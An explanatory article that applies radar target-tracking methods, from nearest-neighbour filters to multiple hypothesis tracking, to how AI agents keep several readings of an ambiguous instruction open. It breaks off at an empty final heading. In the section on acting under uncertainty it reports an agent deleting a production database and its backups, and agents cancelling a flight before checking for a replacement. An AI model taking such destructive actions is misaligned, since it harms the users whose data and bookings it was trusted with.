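# Keeping several interpretations of a user's intent open: lessons from target tracking for AI agents

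## Ambiguous instructions and what it means to commit to one interpretation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or query a database as well as write text. Users instruct such agents in ordinary language, which can often be interpreted in more than one way. Engineers who track aircraft and ships by radar have faced a related problem since the 1970s. They developed methods that keep competing explanations of the same evidence open until later evidence distinguishes between them. An agent might be able to treat instructions in a similar way.

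Suppose an employee tells a database agent to "clean up the customer table before the migration". The agent could put phone numbers and dates into a consistent format. It could merge duplicate records, where the same person appears under slightly different names. Or it could delete customers who have been inactive for years. Each action follows from a different *interpretation*, an account of what the user wants that is specific enough to act on.

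The choice of interpretation affects much more than the first command. An agent that settles on reformatting will leave the number of rows alone, and will probably write a check that the table has as many rows after the job as before. Merging needs a rule for when two records describe one person, a choice of which address to keep, and a way to attach old orders to the remaining record. Deletion needs a cut-off date and a decision about the orders of deleted customers. If the agent has reformatted everything and the employee then mentions that the duplicates were the problem, adding a merge at the end is not enough. The row-count check will flag a correct merge as an error, the migration script may depend on customer numbers never changing, and someone has to find every place that depends on this. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that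 language models tend to settle on an interpretation early. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that after an interpretation was corrected, more traces of it remained in code than in prose or plans.

*Commitment* means acting on one candidate explanation or reasoning only from it, while *deferral* means keeping several open until later evidence separates them. Every job eventually requires commitment, so it isn't a fault in itself. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" only for cases where settling early prevents useful revision. Lin and colleagues say an assistant may commit once one explanation is clearly ahead, or once the remaining uncertainty makes no difference to the output. For example, if the customer table turns out to have no duplicates or inactive customers, only reformatting would change it, so the ambiguity no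 longer affects the result.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of how well coding agents clarify instructions, uses "clean up" as an example of ambiguous terminology. Li, Wu and Chang took clear programming problems and removed the goal, removed a technical premise, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the problems after clarification, compared with 10.37% with a premise missing, 9.76% with the goal missing and 6.71% with a vague term. The order of the last three deserves little weight, because the percentages are consistent with a run on 164 problems, where the largest gap among them would be six problems. The more useful observation is that agents notice missing information fairly readily but notice vague words much less, since an instruction like "clean up the customer table" looks complete.

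An instruction can also be clearly worded but leave out details. *LHAW* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer, from underspecified ones, which lack information needed to complete the task. If the employee had written "delete inactive customers", the verb would be clear, but the cut-off date for inactivity would still be missing.

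*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied that distinction separately to a task's goal, its context (which files, which source) and its constraints (what the agent must not touch). It tested 20 combinations of model and surrounding software on every version of 48 tasks. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three areas, the opposite of what *ClarEval* found. The set-up may partly explain this, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply and left its task unfinished. When Huang and colleagues estimated how agents would have done with full answers, ambiguous goals lowered success more than missing ones.

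The result on constraints is harder to explain away. When constraints were unclear or absent, the agents' task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. If an instruction doesn't mention that the company must keep certain records for legal reasons, nothing in the wording prompts the agent to consider that requirement.

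An agent doesn't need to ask about every detail a user leaves out. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive systems, separates details on which any reasonable choice will satisfy the user from details on which the user has a definite answer but hasn't conveyed it. The employee may not care which date format the agent picks, but probably does care which of two addresses survives a merge.

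Sometimes, though, the user has not settled the goal. Ram and colleagues call this an indeterminate goal: the user would accept some outcomes and reject others, but forms the preference only when faced with them. The employee may have heard that one cleans data before a migration, without ever thinking about inactive customers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, point out that a clarifying question fails here because the user has no answer to give. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. This was a small study of an imaginary purchase, but it suggests that showing the employee a few pairs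 of suspected duplicates might help more than asking about merging policy.

When a user hasn't settled on a goal, the request is also hard to handle for any method that keeps a list of possible goals and waits for evidence to pick the right one, because the right one may not exist yet.

### Beliefs, particles and assistance games

A *hypothesis* is a candidate explanation of the evidence so far. In dialogue the evidence is what the user has said and done, and each hypothesis is an interpretation. A *belief* is a set of hypotheses with a probability or weight on each. Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, where z is a hypothesis, D the dialogue so far and c the user's next message:

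p(z | D, c) ∝ p(c | z, D) × p(z | D)

The last term is the weight the hypothesis had before the message. The middle term, the *likelihood*, is the probability that a user with that goal would have sent that message at that point. The agent multiplies the two for every hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the weights again add up to one.

If the employee adds that the sales team keeps phoning the same people twice, merging duplicates gains weight, because someone with duplicates in mind is more likely to say this than someone thinking about date formats. The other interpretations lose weight but stay in the belief, so a later remark can raise their weight again. An interpretation is permanently removed only if the likelihood of a message under it is zero.

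The arithmetic assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true. The employee may well want the fields reformatted and the duplicates merged, so "reformat and merge" must be a separate hypothesis. Three possible operations give seven non-empty combinations, and the choices of cut-off date and which address to keep add more.

Nobody can write down every interpretation of an English sentence, so a working system needs an approximation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle set in place of the full belief. The set is a finite list of weighted guesses, called *particles*. One particle might be "merge duplicate customers and keep the most recent address", with a large weight, and another might be "delete customers with no orders in five years", with a small one. The agent adjusts the weights as messages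 arrive. However, if the correct interpretation is not on the list, reweighting cannot find it, and the agent may grow confident in the best of several wrong guesses.

Besides a belief about the user's goal, an agent needs a way to decide what to do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take theirs from the theory of assistance games, which they credit to a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In an *assistance game*, a user and an agent share one measure of success, which depends on a goal hidden from the agent. The agent starts with a belief about the goal, learns more from what the user says and does, and chooses actions and questions to serve the goal as well as it can given its remaining uncertainty.

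### The tracking problem

A radar sweeps the sky and returns a batch of reports, called a *scan*. Each report gives a position where something reflected the signal, but doesn't identify the aircraft that caused it. Some reports don't come from aircraft, and an aircraft may produce no report. The tracker, a program that maintains an estimated path (a *track*) for each object, has to work out which report belongs to which object. Engineers call this *data association*.

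In the university lecture *Target Tracking Le 4*, Hendeby and Karlsson (2019) give each report three possible origins: it continues an existing track, starts a new one, or is a false alarm. A hypothesis assigns an origin to every report in the scan at once, because separate choices can contradict each other. In their example, with three tracks and seven reports, picking the best report for each track separately assigns the same report to two aircraft.

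The example also shows how fast the possibilities multiply. Two of the seven reports are too far from every track to continue any of them. Four could continue one track each, and one could continue either of two. If each track takes at most one report, and every leftover report is either a false alarm or a new object, there are 960 consistent hypotheses for this scan, and the next scan multiplies them again. Some trackers immediately choose one hypothesis or blend them into one, while others carry several forward.

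A dialogue has a similar shape, at least on paper:

| In tracking | In dialogue |
|---|---|
| An object with a position | A goal the user has |
| One scan | One user message |
| One report within the scan | One statement or request within the message |
| A false alarm | A remark that has no bearing on the task |
| An object that produced no report | A requirement the user did not mention |
| The start of a new track | A new goal |
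| Data association | Deciding which goal a remark concerns |

This correspondence is a proposal that needs testing against existing systems, and there are already three reasons to doubt it. First, the lecture's probability formula uses the sensor's detection rate and the density of false alarms, which engineers can estimate from sensor data. It is much harder to estimate how often a person who wants duplicates merged would say "clean up". Second, a tracker can generate its hypotheses by rule from its current tracks and reports, whereas the interpretations of an instruction have to be invented. Third, a user may have no settled goal to discover, whereas an aircraft has a position even when the radar misses it.

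Other differences favour the agent. It can ask the user, and it can often postpone the actions that would be hard to undo.

### What an agent can do while it is uncertain

An agent that holds several interpretations can guess, ask, wait, do the work that all of them share, or pursue more than one.

An agent that guesses what the user meant faces no immediate penalty, and it may or may not tell the user that it guessed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes responses that state an assumption and proceed from those that show no sign of noticing the gap in the request. A stated assumption gives the user something to correct, but whether the correction comes in time depends on the action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test environment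 deleted the production database and its backups. In the paper's experiments, agents that acted did so correctly and within bounds in 67.9% of runs when the instruction named a unique target, and in 8.6% when the reference was vaguest and fitted several objects.

Asking works best when the agent has something definite to ask about. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not steadily more often as the intended action became vaguer. Their explanation is that an agent can see several candidate branches or files and ask which one the user means, while a vague aim gives it no such options. If they are right, listing the interpretations of "clean up" would help even an agent that planned to ask immediately, because it could then ask the user to choose among them. The agent can also find some answers itself, for example by querying the table to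 see whether it contains duplicates. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) takes its title from this choice between asking and checking.

Waiting means holding the task until more evidence arrives, perhaps in the user's next message. It differs from merely stopping. Ji and colleagues use the label "defer" for runs that ended in a plan or a dry run with no clear question, and in such a run the agent may have kept no alternatives open. Waiting makes sense if more information is coming and delay does little harm, but a migration date limits how long the agent can wait.

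Some steps are useful under every interpretation. The agent can copy the table, count the likely duplicates and list the customers with no recent orders without changing any records. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, sorts the tools in its test environments by whether they change anything, and 365 of the 541 only read or check. It reports that some agents used tools that make changes too soon, cancelling a flight before finding out that no replacement was available. Taking the shared, harmless steps first would have avoided this, and those steps often produce the evidence needed to tell the interpretations apart.

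The fullest way to keep interpretations open is to work on several at once. The agent could write a script for each, run the scripts on separate copies of the table and show the employee the three results. This would suit a user whose goal is unsettled and who needs to see outcomes before choosing. However, the agent has to do three jobs to deliver one, and the approach works only for actions it can try out on a copy, which excludes sending an email to customers.

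## Trackers that decide at every scan

Many trackers settle what each report means before the next scan arrives, and carry forward one estimate per object. *The probabilistic data association filter* (Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang, 2009) describes two ways to do this, called hard and soft decisions. A hard decision picks the best explanation of the scan and discards the rest, while a soft decision averages over the explanations. Either way, the tracker keeps no record of the separate explanations, so it cannot return to one of them after a later scan.

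### Gates and nearest neighbours

Between scans, a tracker predicts where each object's next report should appear. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, a procedure that maintains an estimate of position and speed together with a measure of how far off that estimate may be. The *gate* is the region around the predicted position outside which the tracker ignores reports for that track. A report z falls inside the gate if

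(z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ) ≤ γ

Here ẑ is the predicted report, and S describes how far and in which directions true reports tend to stray from it. The left side is a squared distance measured in standard deviations, so the gate is an ellipse that stretches in the directions where the prediction is least certain. The constant γ sets its size. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) uses a γ of 13.82 for two-dimensional reports, which lets in 99.9% of true reports. A γ of 9.21 would let in 99%. The larger gate has 1.5 times the area, so on average it lets in 1.5 times as many false reports.

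The nearest-neighbour filter takes the report in the gate with the smallest distance from the prediction and discards the others. It moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction towards that report, and reduces its stated uncertainty as though the report were certainly genuine. If the gate is empty, it keeps the prediction. In *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters*, Li and Bar-Shalom (1996) described this as the most common algorithm then in use for tracking in clutter (false reports).

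They also derived how often the chosen report is the wrong one. In the case they treat as typical, the radar detects the object in 70% of scans, and on average between two and three false reports fall in the gate. Their formulas give a 44% chance that the nearest report is the true one, a 54% chance that it is false, and a 2% chance that the gate is empty. About half of the wrong choices happen in scans where the radar missed the object and only false reports were in the gate.

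The effect on accuracy is worse than those percentages suggest. With the same values, the formulas give a larger expected squared error after the update than before it, so a tracker that skipped the scan would estimate the position better on average. Yet the filter's reported uncertainty shrinks in 98% of scans. This calculation covers one scan and assumes that the tracker's prediction was sound beforehand.

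### Assigning all the reports together

*Global nearest neighbour* assignment chooses origins for all the reports in a scan at once, so no report is assigned to two tracks. In Hendeby and Karlsson's lecture example of three tracks and seven reports, the tracker first lists which reports fall in which gates. Report 5 lies in the gates of tracks 1 and 3, while track 2 shares no report with any other track, so the tracker can split the problem into parts and solve them separately. Instead of 960 hypotheses for the whole scan, it considers 30 possibilities for tracks 1 and 3 and their reports, 8 for track 2 and its reports, and 4 for the two reports outside every gate.

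Next, the tracker scores each permitted pairing of a report with a track:

score = log [ P_d × p(report | track) / (1 − P_d × P_g) ]

P_d is the probability that the radar detects the object, P_g is the probability that a true report lands in the gate, and p(report | track) is the density of reports that the track predicts at the report's location. The score for a false alarm is the logarithm of the density of false alarms. The tracker searches for the consistent hypothesis with the highest total score.

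Suppose report 5 scores 4 with track 1 and 5 with track 3, report 7 scores 3 with track 1, and report 3 scores 1 with track 3. Report 5 is the best match for both tracks. Assigning report 5 to track 3 and report 7 to track 1 gives a total of 8. Assigning report 5 to track 1 and report 3 to track 3 gives 5. Both options leave one report over as a false alarm, so the first is better because its total is higher. Standard algorithms, such as Munkres's, find the best total without listing every combination.

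The false-alarm score lets the tracker reject every report in the gate, which the plain nearest-neighbour filter cannot do. In Li and Bar-Shalom's typical case, the gate extends about 3 standard deviations from the prediction, but a report beyond about 1.6 scores better as a false alarm than as the object. If all the reports in the gate are beyond that distance, the tracker concludes that the radar missed the object.

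### How one wrong association leads to another

Suppose an aircraft flies in a straight line, and the gate extends 60 m to either side of the predicted position. Each update moves the estimated position by 60% of the gap between prediction and report, and changes the estimated sideways speed by 25% of that gap per scan.

In one scan the radar misses the aircraft, and a false report appears 50 m to the aircraft's left. The tracker accepts the report, which moves its estimate 30 m left and adds a leftward drift of 12.5 m per scan. The next gate is therefore centred 42.5 m left of the aircraft. In the second scan the radar detects the aircraft, but another false report appears 70 m to the aircraft's left. The tracker accepts the false report because it is 27.5 m from the centre of the gate, while the true report is 42.5 m away. The estimate is now 59 m off and drifts by 19 m per scan. The third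 gate is centred 78 m from the aircraft, and the true report falls outside it.

From here on the tracker ignores the aircraft even when the radar detects it clearly. If no report falls inside the gate, the tracker may recover, because its uncertainty grows and the gate widens. In clutter, however, a wider gate is also more likely to catch another false report. In *Data Association Algorithms for Multiple Target Tracking*, McMillan and Lim (1990) judged, without measurements to support it, that a nearest-neighbour tracker was unlikely ever to recover from an incorrect association.

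Li and Bar-Shalom ran the filter 500 times in simulated dense clutter with 70% detection, and the average error grew so large that they regard the track as lost. They also note that while a track is diverging, the filter's stated uncertainty usually differs greatly from its real error, so a system that monitored only its own confidence would miss the problem.

Similarly, an agent that has settled on reformatting the customer table may wrongly dismiss the remark about the sales team's repeated phone calls as irrelevant.

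### Averaging over the associations

In *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975) proposed tracking a single object using the probability that each report came from it. The *joint probabilistic data association* filter, or JPDA, extends this to several objects whose gates overlap.

JPDA starts from the joint hypotheses, so that no report has two sources. For tracks 1 and 3 in Hendeby and Karlsson's example there are eight, since the filter leaves new tracks to a separate procedure. It computes a probability for each, then adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain a given pairing. Track 1 takes report 7 in three of the eight: one gives report 3 to track 3, another gives it report 5, and in the last the radar missed that object. The sum of the three is the weight of report 7 for track 1. The update for track j is

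new estimate = prediction + W × Σᵢ wᵢⱼ (reportᵢ − predicted reportⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of report i for track j, and the gain W sets how far the estimate moves. The weights for a track add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that none of the reports came from the object, and it holds the estimate near the prediction.

This makes the failure described above less severe. If the first false report, 50 m to the left, has a weight of 0.2, the estimate moves 6 m instead of 30 m, and the centre of the next gate is 8.5 m from the aircraft instead of 42.5 m. The true report is then much nearer than the second false one and receives most of the weight. Hendeby and Karlsson demonstrate both methods with the same simple motion model. The global nearest-neighbour tracker swapped two tracks' labels and lost one track halfway through. JPDA also swapped labels but lost no tracks.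 These are single demonstrations, but the difference is what one would expect from the update formula.

### When the alternatives exclude each other

Kropfreiter and colleagues give an example in which averaging goes wrong. Two objects sit on a line, one at +1 and one at −1, and the tracker has no information about which is which. A perfect sensor reports +1 and −1. Each report is equally likely to have come from either object, so the estimate for the first object is ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0. The estimate for the second object is also 0, so the tracker places both objects at a point where there is nothing.

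Engineers call this *track coalescence*. Only two joint hypotheses are possible here, and both place one object at each end, but JPDA summarises them with separate weights for each object. Multiplying those weights gives a probability of one quarter that both objects are at +1, which the original hypotheses rule out. The tracks also stay merged, since Kropfreiter and colleagues show that two objects with identical predictions get identical estimates after the next scan.

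The answer 0 is still correct if the goal is to minimize expected squared error. For either object, an estimate of 0 is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. An estimate of +1 is either exactly right or off by 2, so its squared error averages 2. Averaging halves the expected squared error by choosing a position where the object certainly isn't. Someone who needs to know where the two objects are, but not which is which, would do better with a hard decision that puts one at each end. Interpretations of an instruction may not have a midpoint to choose.

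Coraluppi's *Fundamentals and Advances in Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* describes 2010 work by Braca and colleagues on tracking a single object. Once clutter was dense enough, choosing the most probable association did not minimise position error. The most probable association can still be wrong most of the time, and its mistakes may be large, which helps to explain the result. Coraluppi adds that it is generally a good choice in practice.

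Hard decisions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose one object sits just above another, and the tracker always assigns the higher reading to the upper object. Whenever noise reverses the order of the readings, the tracker assigns each to the wrong object, and its estimates end up too far apart. Kropfreiter and colleagues derive the size of this effect, called *track repulsion*, for a single scan. When the true separation is one standard deviation of the sensor error, the average estimated separation is 1.4 standard deviations. When the true separation is three, the average estimate is 3.02, so the bias has almost gone.

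### Comparisons between trackers

Kropfreiter and colleagues tested both effects in simulation, running each scenario 1,000 times. In the main scenario, two objects approached each other, stayed 10 m apart for 100 of the 300 scans, and then separated. The sensor detected each object half the time, and its error had a standard deviation of 10 m. Each scan also contained an average of ten false reports over a square 1,500 m across.

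JPDA's two tracks drew together while the objects were close and stayed too close for about 40 scans after the objects separated. A multiple hypothesis tracker, which kept competing associations open for five scans before choosing, placed its tracks too far apart for as long as the objects travelled together. In a second scenario, the objects were close from the start. JPDA missed one of them until they separated, while the multiple hypothesis tracker created a track for each.

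Deferral therefore helped the tracker find the second object but did not remove the bias in position. Kropfreiter and colleagues attribute repulsion to the final choice of a single best association, and say that the number of hypotheses does not affect it. A system that keeps many alternatives open can still make the errors caused by a hard decision when it finally chooses one.

The tracker that did best overall in these two scenarios did not defer associations. It used belief propagation, an efficient approximate way to compute the weights, and represented each object's position by a set of particles. In the example with +1 and −1, particles can stay in two clusters, one at each end, whereas JPDA's single bell curve would peak at 0. The approximation also exaggerates the weight of likely associations, which moves the method closer to a hard decision. The resulting tracks showed no repulsion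 and much less coalescence than JPDA's.

These results apply mainly to objects that are close together. Relative to the sensor error, false reports were about a hundred times sparser than in Li and Bar-Shalom's simulation, so the ranking might not hold in heavy clutter. *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence* (Blom and Bloem, 2000) gives some evidence that clutter matters. It discusses a filter that computes JPDA's weights and then keeps only the best joint hypothesis. That filter resists coalescence when there are no false reports or missed detections, but is too sensitive to both. Blom and Bloem's own filter, JPDA*, discards only some of the associations, and they report that it copes with both clutter and close objects. Kropfreiter and colleagues confirm that JPDA* greatly reduces coalescence, but say it tracks less well when false reports and missed detections are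 common.

Averaging can also be slow, because JPDA has to go through the joint hypotheses whenever gates overlap. In a scenario where all the objects meet near one point, JPDA's median running time for 300 scans rose from 1.42 seconds with six objects to 84.14 seconds with nine.

### When deciding at once is enough

Hendeby and Karlsson recommend global nearest neighbour for well-separated objects and warn against it for close ones. They add that heavy clutter and a low detection rate can cause trouble. JPDA also works well when objects are far apart. In those conditions one association is usually far more probable than the rest, so waiting for another scan would rarely change the choice.

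Video may often meet these conditions. A person walking at 1.5 m per second moves 5 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, so the prediction has little time to go wrong. By Li and Bar-Shalom's formulas, if the area of uncertainty around the prediction shrinks to a tenth and detection rises from 70% to 95%, the chance that the nearest report is false falls from 54% to under 7%. Appearance can also separate the candidates, as when colour distinguishes a person in a red coat from one in a blue coat even where their positions overlap. The estimated drop in false reports comes from a radar model, and only tests on video could show how often a tracker can safely commit at every frame.

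A high frame rate doesn't help while an object is out of sight. If someone walks behind a van for two seconds, 60 frames pass without a report, the gate widens, and several people may be inside it when the person reappears. If they are dressed alike, the tracker again has to choose between explanations that the current frame cannot separate.

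## Multiple hypothesis tracking

Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps several explanations of all the scans so far, gives each a probability, and uses later reports to decide between them. Because the explanations stay distinct, the tracker can reverse an association it favoured several scans earlier, which nearest-neighbour and averaging trackers can't do.

### Ocean surveillance in the 1970s

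The method grew out of attempts to track ships across whole oceans. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong, Mori and Reid, 2019) explains that this would be easy with continuous sensor coverage, because ships are sparse and slow, but few sensors provide it. After 12 hours without a report, a ship that makes 15 knots can be anywhere within 180 nautical miles of its last known position. If several ships are in the area, the next reported position gives little indication of which ship it belongs to. A report that identified the ship, for example by the characteristics of its radar, was much more useful but not always available, so it made sense to keep the possible associations between reports and ships open until one arrived.

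Donald Reid developed multiple hypothesis tracking at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto, which he had joined in 1976. In Chong and Reid's *Donald Reid, Interviewed by Chee-Yee Chong, March 2024* (2024), Reid recalls suggesting delayed association decisions to Yaakov Bar-Shalom, who worked half a mile away and had already helped develop the averaging approach. Bar-Shalom thought the idea was reasonable. Reid presented the algorithm at a conference in 1978 and published the journal version in 1979.

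He also admits he never had a complete tracking program. He punched the computer cards himself and wrote only enough code to produce the paper's figures. He left the field soon afterwards, so other engineers had to work out how to run the algorithm on problems of realistic size.

### Scoring a hypothesis

An MHT hypothesis assigns an origin to every report received so far. When a new scan arrives, the tracker takes each existing hypothesis, called the *parent*, and lists every consistent way to give the new reports an origin (one of the parent's tracks, a new track or a false alarm). Each complete combination is a *child* hypothesis, with this probability in Hendeby and Karlsson's next lecture, *Target Tracking Le 5* (2019):

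P(child) ∝ P(parent) × β_FA^f × β_NT^n × Π [P_d × p(report | track)] × Π (1 − P_d × P_g)

Here f is the number of reports counted as false alarms in the child, and β_FA is the density of false alarms. n is the number of new tracks, and β_NT is the density at which new objects appear. The first product covers the tracks that received a report, and the second covers those that didn't. P_d and P_g are the detection and gate probabilities, as before. The tracker calculates this value for every child of every parent, then rescales the results into probabilities.

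The formula resembles the one a single-hypothesis tracker uses within a scan, but adds the factor P(parent). This factor includes the evidence from all earlier scans, so the tracker doesn't need to process them again.

Each parent also makes its own predictions, and a wrong association usually leads to bad ones. In the earlier example, a nearest-neighbour tracker accepted a false report and soon lost the aircraft. An MHT tracker would also have kept the hypothesis that the report was false and the radar had missed the aircraft. That hypothesis would still predict roughly the right position, so the next true reports would fit it much better. According to McMillan and Lim, the main hope behind the method is that wrong hypotheses run into a series of improbable events and become dead ends.

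### Two aircraft cross

Suppose aircraft A is flying north of aircraft B. Their paths converge until both reports fall inside both gates, and then the aircraft separate. Either each aircraft has stayed on its own side ("not swapped"), or they have crossed and B is now north of A ("swapped"). The positions slightly favour a crossing, so the probability of "swapped" is 0.55 and that of "not swapped" is 0.45. A tracker that decides at every scan would choose "swapped" and discard the alternative.

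A few scans later, another sensor identifies the northern aircraft as A. If this sensor is right 90% of the time, the probability of that reading is 0.9 under "not swapped" and 0.1 under "swapped". The tracker multiplies:

not swapped: 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405

swapped: 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

The total is 0.46, so the new probability of "not swapped" is 0.405 / 0.46, or 0.88. If a second reading agreed, and its errors were independent of the first's, the probability would rise to 0.985.

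Without the identifying report, the tracker's best choice is right 55% of the time. After one reading, it is right 90% of the time, because the reading is correct 90% of the time and is strong enough to determine the choice whichever aircraft it indicates. If the tracker had already deleted "not swapped", none of its remaining hypotheses would have fitted the reading well, and it would probably have attributed the conflict to a sensor error.

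### How quickly the hypotheses multiply

The example considers only two of the 14 possible hypotheses. With two tracks and two reports, each report could come from track 1, track 2, a new object or a false alarm, which makes 16 combinations. Two of these are ruled out because they assign both reports to the same track.

If both reports fall inside every gate in three successive scans and the tracker deletes nothing, there are at least 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 hypotheses. The full count is 6,520 because some hypotheses start new tracks, and a parent with three tracks has 22 children while a parent with four has 32.

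The number of possible histories grows quickly even for a single object. In McMillan and Lim's notation, N reports in the gate multiply that number by N + 1, since any one of them, or none, may be genuine. With three reports in the gate at each scan, there are more than a million histories after ten scans.

The list can still leave out the correct hypothesis. If two crossing aircraft are too close together for the radar to separate, it may return one report for both. The standard associations don't allow for this because they assign each report to a single source. Chong, Mori and Reid describe trackers that add hypotheses for merged reports, but this makes the list even longer and requires more elaborate ways to manage it.

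### Deleting hypotheses

The simplest remedy is to delete every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Hendeby and Karlsson suggest either setting the threshold at 0.1% or keeping only the most probable hypotheses that together hold 99% of the probability. The tracker then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

A deleted hypothesis can't return, however strongly later evidence would have supported it. Four identifying readings of the kind described above, all agreeing with a hypothesis, would raise it from 0.1% to 87%, but only if the tracker had kept it. Small losses also accumulate. If a tracker discards 1% of the probability at every scan and its probabilities are accurate, the chance that it has deleted the true hypothesis reaches about 40% after 50 scans. This risk isn't visible in the tracker's own figures, because the tracker rescales the remaining probabilities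 after each deletion.

#### Lists of the k best

A threshold doesn't save the work of creating the hypotheses. It is more efficient to generate only the k most probable children, where the designer chooses k. Early trackers used improvised searches to find them, often with poor results, according to Chong, Mori and Reid. In the 1990s, tracking engineers solved this problem with an algorithm that Katta Murty had published in 1968.

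In the earlier assignment example, report 5 scores 4 with track 1 and 5 with track 3, report 7 scores 3 with track 1, and report 3 scores 1 with track 3. If each false alarm scores −1 and we ignore new tracks, the best hypothesis assigns report 7 to track 1 and report 5 to track 3 and treats report 3 as a false alarm, for a total of 3 + 5 − 1 = 7.

To find the second best, Murty's algorithm divides all the other hypotheses into two groups:

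- Hypotheses that do not give report 7 to track 1. The best of these gives report 5 to track 1 and report 3 to track 3, for a total of 4.
- Hypotheses that give report 7 to track 1 but do not give report 5 to track 3. The best of these gives report 3 to track 3, for a total of 3.

The second-best hypothesis is therefore the one with a total of 4. To find the third, the algorithm divides in the same way the group that contained the second, then compares the best remaining hypothesis from every group. Each step is an ordinary assignment problem, which standard methods solve quickly, and the algorithm never has to list all the hypotheses.

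The list is exact for one parent. With many parents, the tracker needs the k best children overall, and shortcuts can miss some of them. One shortcut gives each parent places in proportion to its probability. Brekke and Tokle, in *Hypothesis Exploration in Multiple Hypothesis Tracking with Multiple Clusters*, point out that this reserves many places for probable parents that turn out to have few good children. In 15% of their simulated problems with an average of eight or more objects, the shortcut missed a hypothesis that was more than a tenth as probable as the best one.

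Even an exact list omits every hypothesis ranked below k. For the crossing aircraft, a list with k = 1 contains only "swapped", so the tracker again has to decide at every scan.

#### A deadline for each decision

*N-scan pruning* limits how long a choice can stay open. After each scan, the tracker finds the most probable hypothesis and keeps only the hypotheses that share its assumption from N scans ago. In the lecture *Target Tracking*, Orguner says the method assumes that N scans are always enough to resolve an uncertainty. Orguner recommends an N of at least five.

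With a scan every ten seconds and N = 5, the tracker has 50 seconds after the crossing to decide whether the targets swapped. If the identifying report arrives after 80 seconds, the tracker has already deleted "not swapped" because its probability was 0.45, against 0.55 for "swapped". A fixed deadline therefore fits badly with the problem that led to MHT, in which decisive reports are rare and irregular. A larger N allows more time for these reports, but the number of hypotheses can grow exponentially with N.

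A tracker can also lose the right answer when that answer's probability is split among several descendants. Suppose "swapped" has a total probability of 0.55, divided among three descendants with 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, while "not swapped" has 0.45, divided into 0.30 and 0.15. The most probable single hypothesis has 0.30 and descends from "not swapped", so a tracker that follows it will delete "swapped", even though "swapped" is more probable overall. Adding up the probabilities of each branch's descendants before choosing would avoid this.

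### Merging hypotheses and splitting the problem

Some hypotheses differ only in ways that no longer matter. For example, two may differ on whether an old report was genuine, but many good reports since then have brought their position estimates close together. Reid proposed merging two hypotheses if they have the same number of tracks and the estimates for corresponding tracks are close. The merged hypothesis receives the sum of their probabilities.

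Merging near-identical hypotheses can correct a misleading ranking. If three near-copies have a probability of 0.2 each and a different hypothesis has 0.4, the different hypothesis ranks first. After merging, the near-copies have a combined probability of 0.6 and rank first instead.

The tracker risks merging hypotheses that later evidence would have distinguished. While the two aircraft are side by side, the "swapped" and "not swapped" hypotheses place them in almost the same position, so a test of position alone could merge the two hypotheses. After the aircraft separate, both hypotheses still place one to the north and one to the south, differing only in which is which, so a test that ignored labels would merge them. To merge safely, the tracker should require hypotheses to match on everything a later report could reveal, including identity.

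#### Independent clusters

*Clustering* splits the tracks into groups that share no reports and keeps a separate list of hypotheses for each group, so the tracker doesn't have to store every combination of hypotheses from different groups.

Suppose ten pairs of aircraft cross in ten different places, each with the same probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 as before. A single list needs 1,024 hypotheses to cover every combination. The most probable hypothesis, in which all ten pairs have swapped, has a probability of 0.25%. A deletion threshold of 0.1% would remove 638 hypotheses, which together account for almost half of the total probability. If each pair has its own cluster, the ten clusters need 20 hypotheses in total, and the same threshold deletes none of them.

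Clusters can also shrink as questions are settled. *Use of Multiple Sensors in Wide-Area Correlation/Tracking of Ships* (Mitzel et al.) describes a program that stores each cluster as a table, with a column for each report. Once a group of reports certainly belongs to one ship, the program moves their columns to a new cluster with a single hypothesis, leaving any uncertainty about other ships in the old cluster. If every hypothesis treats a report as a false alarm, the program deletes its column.

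Two clusters stop being independent when tracks from both have the same report in their gates. The tracker must then combine the clusters, and two lists of 150 hypotheses give 22,500 pairs of parents before it considers any new associations. Brekke and Tokle designed a search that finds the best child hypotheses across all these pairs without working through every pair.

Brekke and Tokle tested their search on 80,000 assignment problems from simulated tracking. Three quarters of the problems had only one cluster with one object, which left little to decide. To see how much a limited list misses in the harder problems, they compared lists of 150 hypotheses with a list of 1,000. For problems with an average of eight or more objects, the list of 150 from their search missed at least 20% of the probability in one case out of ten, while the list from the proportional shortcut missed at least 29%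 equally often.

### Storing tracks instead of hypotheses

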